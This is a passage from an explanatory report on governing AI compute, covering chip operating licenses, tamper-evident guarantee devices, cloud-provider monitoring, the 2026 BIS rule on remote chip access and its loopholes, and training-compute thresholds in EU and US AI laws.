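An operating license is a signed message that allows a chip to work for a limited time once the chip has verified the signature. A remote "stop" command would be less reliable, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block it. If a smuggler moved 500 licensed chips from Johor to China, the authority would only have to withhold the next license. Ansari describes a version from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so the 500 chips would do the work of five.

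Another design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small circuits across the chip. Each would halt a piece of essential logic once its allowance of computation ran out, so an attacker could not defeat the license by disabling one circuit. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Both approaches have commercial precedents. Intel sells licenses that unlock extra features on its processors, and Nvidia has used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

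A cap on links would restrict how many chips can work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. If the chips were H100s, the group alone could perform about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, less than half a percent of 10^26. It could still serve users, because text needs little bandwidth. Training across many groups is much harder, because they must repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is two terabytes. Sending it would take 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second, a limit on which BIS once asked for comment, compared with about two seconds over the H100's fast links.

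Those 33 minutes matter less if developers can train with fewer exchanges. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. A trillion-parameter model is a hundred times larger, so the cap still has some use, but an authority that adopted one would have to expect to tighten it. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing.

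### FlexHEG: a sealed device beside the chip

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could report on a chip's work, restrict it, or both. The concept comes from David Dalrymple, a co-author of the report by Petrie and colleagues. A FlexHEG has two parts: a "guarantee processor", which is a small computer that monitors the data going into and out of the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure that protects the processor and the chip from tampering. The processor's design would be public so that rival states could check it for hidden functions.

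Suppose several states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP without their approval. A company planning a training run first declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor encrypts its output with the keys of the declared chips, so that no other chips can read it and join the run. During training, the processors pass receipts along with the results. If the total reaches 10^26 FLOP without approval, they block the next operation. A FlexHEG set up only for verification would instead let the training continue and sign a truthful total. The parties could change the rules through firmware updates, which the device might require every three months.

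The enclosure is the harder part to build. One option is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, so that cutting through them changes the mesh's electrical resistance. The device would then erase its keys, and it could also destroy the chip by discharging a capacitor into it or blowing microscopic fuses. But the enclosure must release heat while staying sealed, and one Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. A larger enclosure holding many chips would be quicker to design, but it would need spare chips inside because technicians could not replace the ones that fail.

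IBM and Private Machines sell security devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification standard for such hardware. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, but Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They suggest replacing the network card, which handles the data a chip exchanges with other servers, as a faster way to start. Amazon already fits its own network cards in some Nvidia systems.

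Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. The chips would enforce the agreed rules by themselves, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. This requires software without exploitable bugs. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) argued that such software is possible, citing a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But even perfect software can't detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone searching for security holes means to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also get around the limit by training several smaller models, each below it, and combining them into one system.

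For these reasons, Dalrymple and his co-authors concluded that the full vision is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. They expect inspectors would have to visit the devices from time to time, which would require a registry of owners and locations. The original idea was meant to avoid such a registry.

### What exists today

The table combines Ansari's ratings from April 2026 with the state of development that the two FlexHEG reports described a year earlier.

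| Stage | Part | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| In chips on sale | Root key, secure boot, attestation | Present in Nvidia's H100 |
| In chips on sale | Confidential computing | Present in the H100, within one server as of April 2025 |
| In chips on sale | Counters for FLOP and data traffic | Present in the H100, but for debugging, with little protection against tampering |
| Prototype or early software | Signed training records | EQTY Lab and Mithril Security |
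| Prototype or early software | FlexHEG device that measures power use | Covers one source of evidence, without the full set of rules |
| Prototype or early software | Private model tests | Hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer |
| On paper | Weight fingerprints, operating licenses for AI chips, complete FlexHEG | Technically plausible, but in need of research |
| On paper | Link caps built into chips, approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative, in Ansari's rating |

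The chips on sale can thus identify themselves and their firmware, while most of the parts that would restrict a training run remain designs.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

In all of these designs, the party under inspection keeps the chip. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect an owner with unlimited physical access to be able to undermine attestation and secure boot. For example, physically tampering with a chip can make it accept firmware the manufacturer never signed. But most such attacks damage the chip, so an inspector who examines a random sample has a good chance of noticing them.

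Ansari therefore argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, not withstand every attack. This is a reasonable standard for a company under a functioning legal system, because the company would have to tamper with thousands of chips and keep its employees quiet. Petrie and Aarne likewise think that existing confidential computing may be good enough for domestic regulation, but probably not against a sophisticated opponent that controls the site.

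Flaws in firmware can defeat the system without any physical attack. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and root keys. Not all of them were necessarily exploitable, and the count partly depends on how hard people looked. But an auditor may accept a signed log and learn months later that the firmware behind it was vulnerable.

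Manufacturers can fix most firmware with an update, but not code built permanently into the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is a strong argument for putting the checks in a separate device, such as a small processor or a network card, which costs much less to replace than the AI chip.

The manufacturer holds the key that signs the firmware, so it could sign a version that secretly skips the logging. A US regulator might trust Nvidia not to do this, but a Chinese one would have little reason to. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly selected chips. Another option is to install processors from several manufacturers and compare their outputs, although Petrie and Aarne warn that one compromised processor might then be enough to sabotage the chip.

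### How long a new feature takes to spread

Old chips without the feature would remain in use for years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading designs. Using data from Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the time between the launch of a new generation and the point when the previous one is no longer useful for frontier training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers began in December 2026, the older chips would stop being useful for frontier training between mid-2030 and late 2034. The upper figure is close to the eight years that Ansari cites.

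Most installed compute could have the feature sooner than that. If installed AI compute doubles every year and every new chip has the feature, these chips will provide half of it after one year and seven-eighths after three. If it doubles every two years, reaching those shares will take two and six years. Design work would add one to four years, so the feature would reach half of installed compute in two to six years. It would take longer if manufacturers kept selling older models.

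But a majority is not enough to enforce a fixed limit. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023 alone. Not all were H100s, but the 32,500 H100s in the company's run equal less than 1% of that number. Old chips make up a smaller share of the total each year, but their number falls only as they fail or their owners scrap them. This matters less for a rule that applies only to the largest runs of the day, because those runs also grow.

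Retrofitting existing chips could shorten the wait. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Firmware updates would be even faster, but they require chips that already have secure boot and a manufacturer that agrees to sign the new version. Either way, an authority would first have to find the old chips and get their owners to cooperate, and an owner planning a secret run would refuse.

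### Who could switch the chips off

An authority that can withhold licenses to stop dangerous projects can also withhold them over a trade dispute. Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling compute "would have significant potential for abuse". Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one authority this kind of leverage. If only the US government could issue licenses, it would have that leverage over every foreign buyer.

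Petrie and colleagues reply that several major states should have to approve any rule, so that none can use the system for its own ends. This protects owners well when signatures are needed to add a restriction, because any one state can block it. But a chip with an operating license stops unless the signatures arrive, so if five governments must all sign, any one of them can shut the chips down by doing nothing. If only one signature is needed, no government can shut them down alone, but a developer needs just one friendly government to continue a forbidden project.

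More generally, if a license needs k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. If three of five governments must sign, any three can allow a project or block it. This rule would protect a chip owner against one or two hostile governments, but not against three acting together.

The signers could also change the approval rule through a later update. Preventing this would require a permanent layer of firmware that rejects such changes, which Petrie and colleagues consider probably infeasible in early versions. Ansari found no prototype of a system that requires several parties to approve a training run, and lists basic open questions, such as who would manage the keys and what should happen when a signer does not respond.

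Other proposals limit the damage that refusing a license could do. A chip without a license could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses, such as working in small clusters or running approved models. But an authority could not reliably force owners to update these permissions, so any loophole might stay open. Baker and colleagues suggest that each state could issue licenses for its own chips while its rival monitors the devices that issue them. The rival would know about every license but could not withhold any.

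The simplest protection is to build devices that only report. Petrie and colleagues argue that such devices would give states no new coercive power. A regulator that can already fine a company or close its data center would lose little by using only these. Enforcement by the chip itself adds most where no court or inspector can reach the owner, as with smuggled chips or a rival state's data centers. But a foreign government that fears a remote shutdown has the most reason to object in those same cases.

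## Rules enforced by cloud providers and data centers

Chips that refuse unlicensed work are mostly still designs, but a cloud provider can already stop a customer's work by closing the account. Heim and colleagues propose that regulators use this power as they already use that of banks, which must verify who their customers are and block illicit payments, and airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Few companies can rent out enough chips to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), so regulators would have far fewer firms to supervise than they do in banking.

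### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles and judged in 2024 how well providers could perform each.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protects the building, hardware and network, so that nobody steals a customer's model | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against a state's hackers |
| Record keeping | Keeps data on who used how much compute, and when | Providers already did this |
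| Verifying | Checks who the customer is and whether its usage matches what it declared | Likely feasible for identity and for the type and size of large jobs, but not for code or data |
| Enforcing | Refuses, slows or stops a customer's computing | Easy for a whole account, but not for one particular model |

The list includes securing because the other three roles no longer help once a thief can run a copy of the model's weights elsewhere.

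Heim and colleagues would let cloud providers withhold most of their records from the government until they receive a warrant or another legal demand, though regulators might require a prompt report of any very large training run. After an accident, investigators could use the records to trace a harmful model to the customer that trained it, even if that customer had kept no useful records of its own.

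If the law requires the company with the trillion-parameter model to notify the government before training, the provider could ask for proof before handing over the 32,500 chips. If the company claims to be training only several small models, the provider could compare that claim with how the chips behave. If the two don't match, the provider could stop the job, hold back some of the chips or refer the case to the regulator.

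### Reading a job from the outside

A provider's bills show how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. From these, the provider can calculate the most computation a training run on those chips could have used. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days can perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, even if every chip runs at peak speed throughout. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP from the bill alone. Heim and colleagues consider billing data very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify.

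The bill doesn't show whether 32,500 chips trained one large model, trained ten small ones or answered users' questions. To find out, the provider has to measure power use and network traffic. During a large training run, the chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data with each other in regular patterns and send little to the internet. A chatbot's chips are busier when more people use it, and they exchange data with the internet all day. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected such measurements to improve their services.

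Early tests of this method went well. Heim and colleagues cite programs that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy after being trained on an MIT dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Other researchers reached similar accuracy on various high-performance computing jobs, some using only data on power use. But most of these researchers ran the jobs themselves on only a few types and sizes of hardware, and real customers' use varies much more.

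Even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of them frontier training runs, and the program misjudged 5% of each group, the program would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and about 50 other jobs. A regulator that punished every flagged customer would be wrong about five times out of six.

Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers ask large customers what they plan to run, check the answers automatically and investigate doubtful cases. Providers would use the measurements to choose which customers to question, but would have to get proof elsewhere.

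A customer can also disguise a job, for example by adding pauses or useless traffic. This would probably slow the job down, and if the $390 million run took 20% longer, it would cost another $78 million in rent. Some developers would pay that to avoid a ban, but few would pay it to avoid filling in a form. Training can also look like serving users, because developers now refine models through reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating answers for a program to grade.

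### From Executive Order 14110 to the AI Diffusion Rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave US cloud providers mainly a record-keeping role. It directed the Commerce Department to make them identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. The identity checks resembled the know-your-customer checks that banks perform. Heim and colleagues wanted the duties to cover domestic customers too, if they used enough compute to train a frontier model. Commerce proposed a rule in early 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

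In the same month, just before Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulated chip sales instead. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries, and controlled the weights of some models. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a customer could have received about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a license. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced it would not enforce it.

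This left a gap that Chinese companies were already using. They could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. An October 2023 rule had banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not state whether that included renting. BIS had also advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no hardware, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, and data centers in the region used some of those chips to serve Chinese customers.

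In mid-January 2026, the House overwhelmingly passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would close the gap by extending export controls to the use of AI chips through the cloud (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had itself called for the bill, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. BIS has now acted without it, which leaves the agency's authority over computing services open to challenge.

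### The BIS rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it now. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may still change it.

The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if the seller knows that they are going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. TPP, or total processing performance, is the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. It is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per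 second, times the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group, so 758 H100s just exceed the limit.

Take the provider in Johor with 10,000 chips, and assume that they are all H100s. It may rent 757 of them to a Chinese company without a license, but not 758. Several provisions make this limit harder to avoid:

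- A Chinese company gains nothing by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule looks at the ultimate parent.
- The provider can't offer 400 chips in Johor and another 400 at a site in Indonesia if the two are "linked data centers". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), these are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.
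- The limit also applies when the provider's customer is not restricted but trains models for a restricted company, takes part in the training or supplies models to it.
- A provider that bought its chips lawfully needs a license if it later starts renting too many of them to restricted companies. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, even though the chips stay where they are.

The seller has to show that it didn't know of a forbidden use. Under export-control law, knowing includes being aware that such a use is highly probable. BIS expects sellers to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use until the seller resolves the doubt, so a seller can't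 protect itself by not asking.

Data centers that were already serving restricted companies on a significant scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that applying by then is not enough, and that the rule does not define a "significant volume" of compute. Data centers that continue serving these companies without a license "face future export restrictions", so BIS would punish a provider mainly by cutting off its supply of new chips. That would hurt a provider that needs to keep growing much more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

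#### Five countries that now need licenses

Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license regardless of their intended use, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule requires licenses for shipments to the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. A Malaysian-owned provider in Johor would therefore need a license for each new shipment, even if all its customers were local.

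A recipient with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent is exempt in the five countries if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS every month. The reports must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). They would give BIS much of the information a chip registry needs about these companies, but not each chip's serial number or device key.

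#### The exemption for recommender systems

A provider may exceed the limit if it supplies the extra compute only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and on social media. Systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify. Details of the arrangement must be filed with BIS. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found an inconsistency, because the rule's preamble also says that providers serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days.

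A provider can apply the limit just by counting chips, but the exemption depends on what the chips compute. A Chinese social media company that rents 5,000 H100s to rank videos could use the same chips to train a chatbot. Measurements of power and network traffic might reveal the switch, but nobody has shown that they can reliably distinguish the two uses in a commercial data center. Without a reliable measurement, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or rely on the customer's promise.

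#### The older 50% test

BIS also claims that its October 2023 rule already covered some rentals. By its reading, sellers have needed a license since then if a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data center's total compute from abroad. BIS encourages companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several of the agency's claims about past deployments as contestable, and BIS's earlier advice on computing services seems to contradict them. Nvidia had told data-center operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

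For the provider in Johor, the older 50% test would let a Chinese company rent up to 5,000 of the 10,000 chips, so the new limit is much stricter. In a small data center, the older test is stricter. A provider that rents 600 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company stays within the new limit but fails the 50% test.

### What the limit catches

The limit applies to how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. At 16 bits per number, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^17 at 40% utilization. The time needed for a given training run follows from that:

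| Training compute | Time at the limit, 16-bit numbers | Time at the limit, 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 12 days | 6 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The last column assumes the same utilization. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train with them needs half the time. These figures would be nearly the same for newer chips, because the limit allows fewer of them. For example, 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough to exceed it.

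The limit therefore stops a restricted company from renting enough chips at one data center to train a frontier model. Completing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take 32,500 H100s, which is 43 times the number that would trigger a license. The company could still train smaller models or modify existing ones.

A customer with 757 H100s could also run a large model that someone else had trained. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fit in the memory of 25 H100s, so the customer could run at most about 30 copies. That is too few for a mass-market service, but it might be enough for a group of hackers or a military research team. The limit therefore only partly addresses BIS's stated worries, which include cyber-espionage and weapons development.

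The limit can also give odd results because it ignores how long the chips are rented. As worded, it requires a provider to get a license to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company for one day, when the chips would perform less than 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The provider could rent out 700 H100s for five years without a license, even though they could perform more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time.

The rule does not apply to data centers in the United States because, according to the National Law Review, it covers exports and transfers within foreign countries. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without triggering it, though other US laws might prevent this. Executive Order 14110 would have required the Texas provider to identify the customer and report a large training run. Now that the order has been revoked, a company may face stricter checks when renting American chips in Malaysia than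 in the United States.

### How a customer could avoid the checks

A provider usually sees only the company that signs the contract. Suppose a reseller in Singapore rents 3,000 H100s in Johor and passes 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The rule covers such indirect access, but the chip seller would need reliable information about the developer, which is its customer's customer's customer. Katten recommends that data centers prohibit resale to restricted companies in their contracts and reserve the right to audit customers and suspend service. Those terms help only if someone conducts the audits. The presumption of knowledge also has limited effect here, because it applies when a data center fails to answer. If the data center gives a false but plausible answer, the seller may lack knowledge and therefore have no duty to apply for a license.

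Hidden ownership is a similar problem. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information that providers collect, such as names, addresses and internet locations. They suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns a company. This is affordable if only a few customers use enough compute to matter. At $5.60 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost about $37 million a year, so a thorough investigation would add little to the price. But Heim and colleagues were considering customers with tens of thousands of chips, and a limit of 758 will cover many more customers.

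Customers could also stay under the limit by splitting their rentals among providers. If a Chinese company rented 750 H100s from each of twelve unconnected providers, it would have 9,000 chips, and no provider would exceed the limit. Training one model across so many sites is difficult, but the company could easily train a different model at each site or use all the sites to serve customers. Banks call it structuring when a client splits a large payment into small ones to avoid an automatic report. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report in a standard format, so that someone can add up the figures. The BIS rule doesn't provide for this, because its monthly reports cover chip shipments, not rentals.

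Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that it is unclear whether the rule's limit applies to each restricted company separately or to all the restricted companies using one data center combined. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in Johor, the provider is over the limit if they are counted together but far below it if they are counted separately. BIS could settle this when it responds to comments. Until then, a cautious provider would count them together.

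Electricity data would not fill these gaps. A customer at the limit of 758 H100s would draw less than one megawatt, at about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, where such a customer would be a small tenant. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could reveal missing chips or a site that draws much more power than its declared chips need, but not who rents the chips.

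When a developer owns its data center, there is no separate provider to check it. This gap is small for restricted companies, since selling them advanced chips already required a license and they would have to get the chips through smugglers or a front company. It matters much more for rules on domestic developers such as Google and Meta. Treating a developer's own use as a customer's, as Heim and colleagues propose, removes the legal excuse for not reporting, but the developer would still keep both the provider's and the customer's records, so an auditor would need outside evidence to check them. Even a separate provider may not be very independent, since some have close partnerships with one developer, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI, and would lose a great deal of money by cutting it off.

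### Privacy

These roles would require providers to monitor their own customers, who often rent computers for work they want to keep secret. Governments could also misuse the records, for example to spy on foreign competitors or political opponents. Heim and colleagues answer that regulators need only a few facts about a few companies: who the customer is, how many chips it used, for how long and for what type of job. Providers already hold most of this information, and the rules would not affect people who rent only a few chips. Data protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR mainly protect people and place fewer limits on data about companies.

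This is a good answer when a provider counts the chip-hours of a customer with thousands of chips. It is less convincing for detailed measurements from individual machines, some of which might reveal details of a customer's data, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge. Google and Microsoft rent out chips but also sell their own AI models, so a customer might reasonably not want them to study how its training runs work.

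The BIS rule requires information about owners and about customers' customers. Some of that is personal, and some would go to the company selling the chips as well as to the government. A Malaysian provider, for example, might have to show an American server maker client details that it would never give a competitor. BIS could reduce this exposure by letting data centers file the names directly with the agency and give the seller only a confirmation, but BIS would then have to check the names itself in every country where American chips are for rent.

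## Compute thresholds as legal triggers

Most laws aimed at AI developers set a threshold for the total number of operations used to train a model, unlike the BIS limit on rented chips. Once a model passes the threshold, its developer takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan.

### Why laws start with a training total

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them early. Developers can't test a model before it is trained, but they have to reserve thousands of chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission chose compute partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that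 developers can estimate fairly easily, though it concedes that the number is an "imperfect proxy" for ability.

A high threshold also exempts small companies. At the rental price used earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $390 million and one of 10^25 FLOP about $39 million, so no university or small startup will reach either threshold by accident.

### The triggers in force and proposed

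The European Union sets the lower threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classified as a model with systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

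US laws set the threshold ten times higher. California's Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, this figure mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, uses the same figure.

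| Law or bill | Status | Training compute | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test |
| California SB 53 | Enacted | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
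| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | More than 10^26 operations | No test |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | More than 10^26 operations | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending |

California and New York have both changed their size tests. California's legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million, then raised it to $500 million to meet objections, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis. New York started with a spending test. PYMNTS reported that it covered developers that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models, and that it also reached distilled models (those that learn from a larger model's outputs) costing over $5 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

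*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would combine the two approaches. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, a "large" developer is one that in the past 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Another federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would apply a revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

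### What counts toward the total

These laws agree on the unit much more than on what to add up. Suppose a developer builds a model called Heron and keeps a complete record of the compute it spent:

| Work | Compute (FLOP) | EU guidelines | California's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main run on a large dataset | 7.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
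| Generating private synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers | 0.3 × 10^25 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | 0.1 × 10^25 | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Heron took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train by the EU method. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That gives 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the state's threshold. Heron would be over the threshold if generating the synthetic data was part of the "original training run", which the statute leaves unclear.

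The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no detailed counting rule, and it defines "computing power" to include resources used to validate, deploy and run models. Under a broad reading, every row of the table could count, for a total of 1.34 × 10^26. A court might still read the bill more narrowly, because it covers only systems "trained using" the threshold amount of computing power.

Heron passes the EU threshold during pre-training, so the counting rule makes no difference to its status. The rule would matter for a model a tenth the size, which would total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts only if the public cannot access the data, so the developer could publish it and bring the total down to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Publishing would give competitors useful data, but some developers might accept that to avoid the extra duties.

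The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for experiments does not count if they improved the model only through what people learned from them. But if the developer abandons a run and later builds on its weights, the compute behind those weights does count. An auditor therefore needs to know where the final weights came from, because the same chip-hours may or may not count depending on whether the resulting weights were reused.

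Developers may use any estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission also counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits each number uses. An auditor who estimates operations from chip-hours and assumes 16-bit numbers could miss half of them if the developer used the faster 8-bit format.

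The guidelines also set a second, much lower threshold. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters. Passing this threshold isn't conclusive either, since a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is too narrow in its abilities to be general-purpose.

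### Changes to someone else's model

In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the legal provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model posed systemic risk, the AI Act presumes that the modified version does too.

Whether a company that modifies a model exceeds the legal limit can depend on what the original developer published. Suppose the company downloads a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and trains it further with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The limit is a third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company is well below it. But if the original developer never disclosed its total and the company can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the same training exceeds.

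In California, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The company that added 5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore probably not one, although the law is not entirely clear. The statute's definition of a frontier model counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model" without specifying whether that model may be someone else's.

These rules make sense if a small amount of extra training makes only a small difference. That is not always true for safety. For example, researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2 Chat for $200. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its one-third test.

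### How better algorithms erode a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, for example through better model designs and cleaner data. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = log 10 ÷ log r

| Yearly reduction | Time for a tenfold drop | Compute after two years for an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP |
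|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |

At the slowest of these rates, an ability that now requires a model above California's compute threshold will be available in a model below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

Nobody knows the true rate precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, so a tenfold drop could take 1.4 to 3.9 years. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the rate at perhaps 4-fold a year. The 6-fold rate in the table is slightly faster than the paper's range, and the 16-fold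 rate is far faster.

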